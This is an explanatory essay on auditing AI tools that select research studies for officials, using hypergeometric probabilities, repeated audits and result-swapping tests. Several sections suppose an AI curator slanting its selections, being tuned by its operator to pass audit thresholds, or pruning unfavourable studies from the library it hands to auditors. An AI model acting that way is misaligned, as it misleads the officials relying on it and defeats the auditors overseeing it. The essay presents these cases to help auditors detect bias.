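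The larger the share of relevant studies a tool keeps, the less it can mislead. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* reports that AI screening generally keeps between 87.8% and 95.8% of them. If 40 of 100 relevant studies were unfavourable and a tool dropped 10, at worst all 10 would be unfavourable, leaving 30 of 90, or 33% instead of 40%. A tool that kept only 50 could leave out all 40 unfavourable studies.

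People miss studies too. Flemyng's statement cites an estimate that one person screening abstracts alone has a 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. If an AI tool that misses 12% also checked the abstracts, and its mistakes were unrelated to the person's, together they would miss less than 2%. Their mistakes are probably somewhat related, since a badly written abstract can confuse both.

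It isn't yet clear how well these tools work in practice. Cochrane chose two of them, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions to test in real reviews, and expected results in the latter part of 2026.

All of this guidance is for people who produce formal reviews, not for an official who asks a chat tool for a briefing. Governments have general rules on AI that may apply, and *Reporting the use of AI in horizon scanning* lists four such documents from the UK. It collected 139 items on reporting AI use, mostly from these and two research guidelines. Of the 139, 65 came from the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies publish records about the algorithms they use, and one came from the guidance to civil servants on using AI.

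Officials can learn about a tool's general weaknesses from a public record, but the record can't list the studies the tool left out of a particular briefing. A rule would be more useful if it required each AI briefing to state how many studies the system found, how it chose among them and where to find the full list. An operator could still supply a false total or a misleading selection rule, so somebody would have to check both.

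### Auditing an AI curator

An auditor could check a curator by compiling a library of studies, asking the curator for a selection and comparing the two. Suppose the library holds 100 studies, of which 40 are unfavourable to a treatment. The curator shows ten studies, and only one is unfavourable. If the curator had chosen at random, the probability of k unfavourable studies would be

C(40, k) × C(60, 10 − k) / C(100, 10)

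where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This gives 0.44% for no unfavourable studies and 3.42% for exactly one, or about 3.9% for one or fewer.

A result this unlikely is suspicious, but it doesn't prove bias, because about four in a hundred curators choosing at random would show one or no unfavourable studies. A single audit would also miss most curators with a milder slant. The table compares a curator that chooses at random with one whose chance of making a given selection halves each time an unfavourable study replaces a favourable one.

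| Unfavourable studies among the ten | Random choice | Mildly slanted curator |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | 4% | 21% |
| Two | 12% | 28% |
| Three | 22% | 27% |
| Four | 26% | 16% |
| Five or more | 36% | 8% |

An auditor who objected only to one or fewer unfavourable studies would catch the mildly slanted curator about a fifth of the time. Repeating the audit on different topics works much better. With ten libraries of the same make-up, a curator that chose at random would show on average about 40 unfavourable studies among 100, and would show 31 or fewer only about 3% of the time. The mildly slanted curator would show about 26 on average, and would show 31 or fewer about 90% of the time. The topics have to differ because repeating a question provides no new evidence if the system always answers it the same way.

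Repeated audits also make the test harder to game. An operator who knew the threshold could have the system include exactly two unfavourable studies each time and pass every audit. Over ten audits, though, it would show only 20 unfavourable studies in 100, which would almost never happen by chance. A system that always gave each side five studies would also pass any one audit, but its total of 50 would stand out.

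The auditor should measure how strong the results are as well as count them. In the twenty-study library, a quarter of the studies are discouraging, so a selection of four encouraging studies and one discouraging study roughly matches the library's proportions. But if the curator picks the four strongest encouraging studies and a discouraging one with four successes, a naive official ends up at 97%, compared with 69% to 77% for a typical random selection.

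### When an honest curator fails the audit

A curator can have a good reason not to choose at random from the whole library. Suppose the official asked about the approved dose, and 50 of the 100 studies used it. Five of those were unfavourable, as were 35 of the 50 studies of lower doses. A curator that picked ten approved-dose studies at random would show at most one unfavourable study about 74% of the time, so the selection that looked suspicious against the whole library would be ordinary for studies of the approved dose.

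The rule may be reasonable, but it may not be neutral, because regulators approve the doses that do well. Mohseni and colleagues describe a similar problem in journalism, where a preference for novel findings can distort what readers believe, even though it is generally compatible with professional norms as long as each report is accurate. An auditor who finds a skew therefore has to learn what rule produced it and whether that rule suits the question.

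One way to test whether an AI curator selects studies by their results would be to give it a closed library and swap the results between studies, leaving their topics, doses, sizes and journals unchanged. A curator that chose by relevance would pick the same studies as before. If its choices followed the results to different studies, relevance couldn't explain the skew in its selection. The test would work only if the system relied on the files and didn't recognise the real studies behind them.

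### Who decides what is in the library

The audit fails if the curator also supplies the library. Suppose the curator drops 33 of the 40 unfavourable studies before the audit, perhaps by calling them outdated or low-quality. The auditor then receives 67 studies, seven of them unfavourable. A random selection of ten would include one or no unfavourable studies about 72% of the time, so the curator would pass easily. The auditor could not detect the omission by analysing the 67 studies alone.

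Auditors need a list of studies from someone other than the curator, such as a trial registry or a systematic review by people with no stake in the curator. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* is one independent check. It tracks which US trials are overdue to report and which sponsors are responsible.

Even an independent list will leave out evidence if the research behind it was incomplete. For example, an auditor who checked a summary of the older antidepressants against the trials in medical journals would have missed the negative trials that companies never published.
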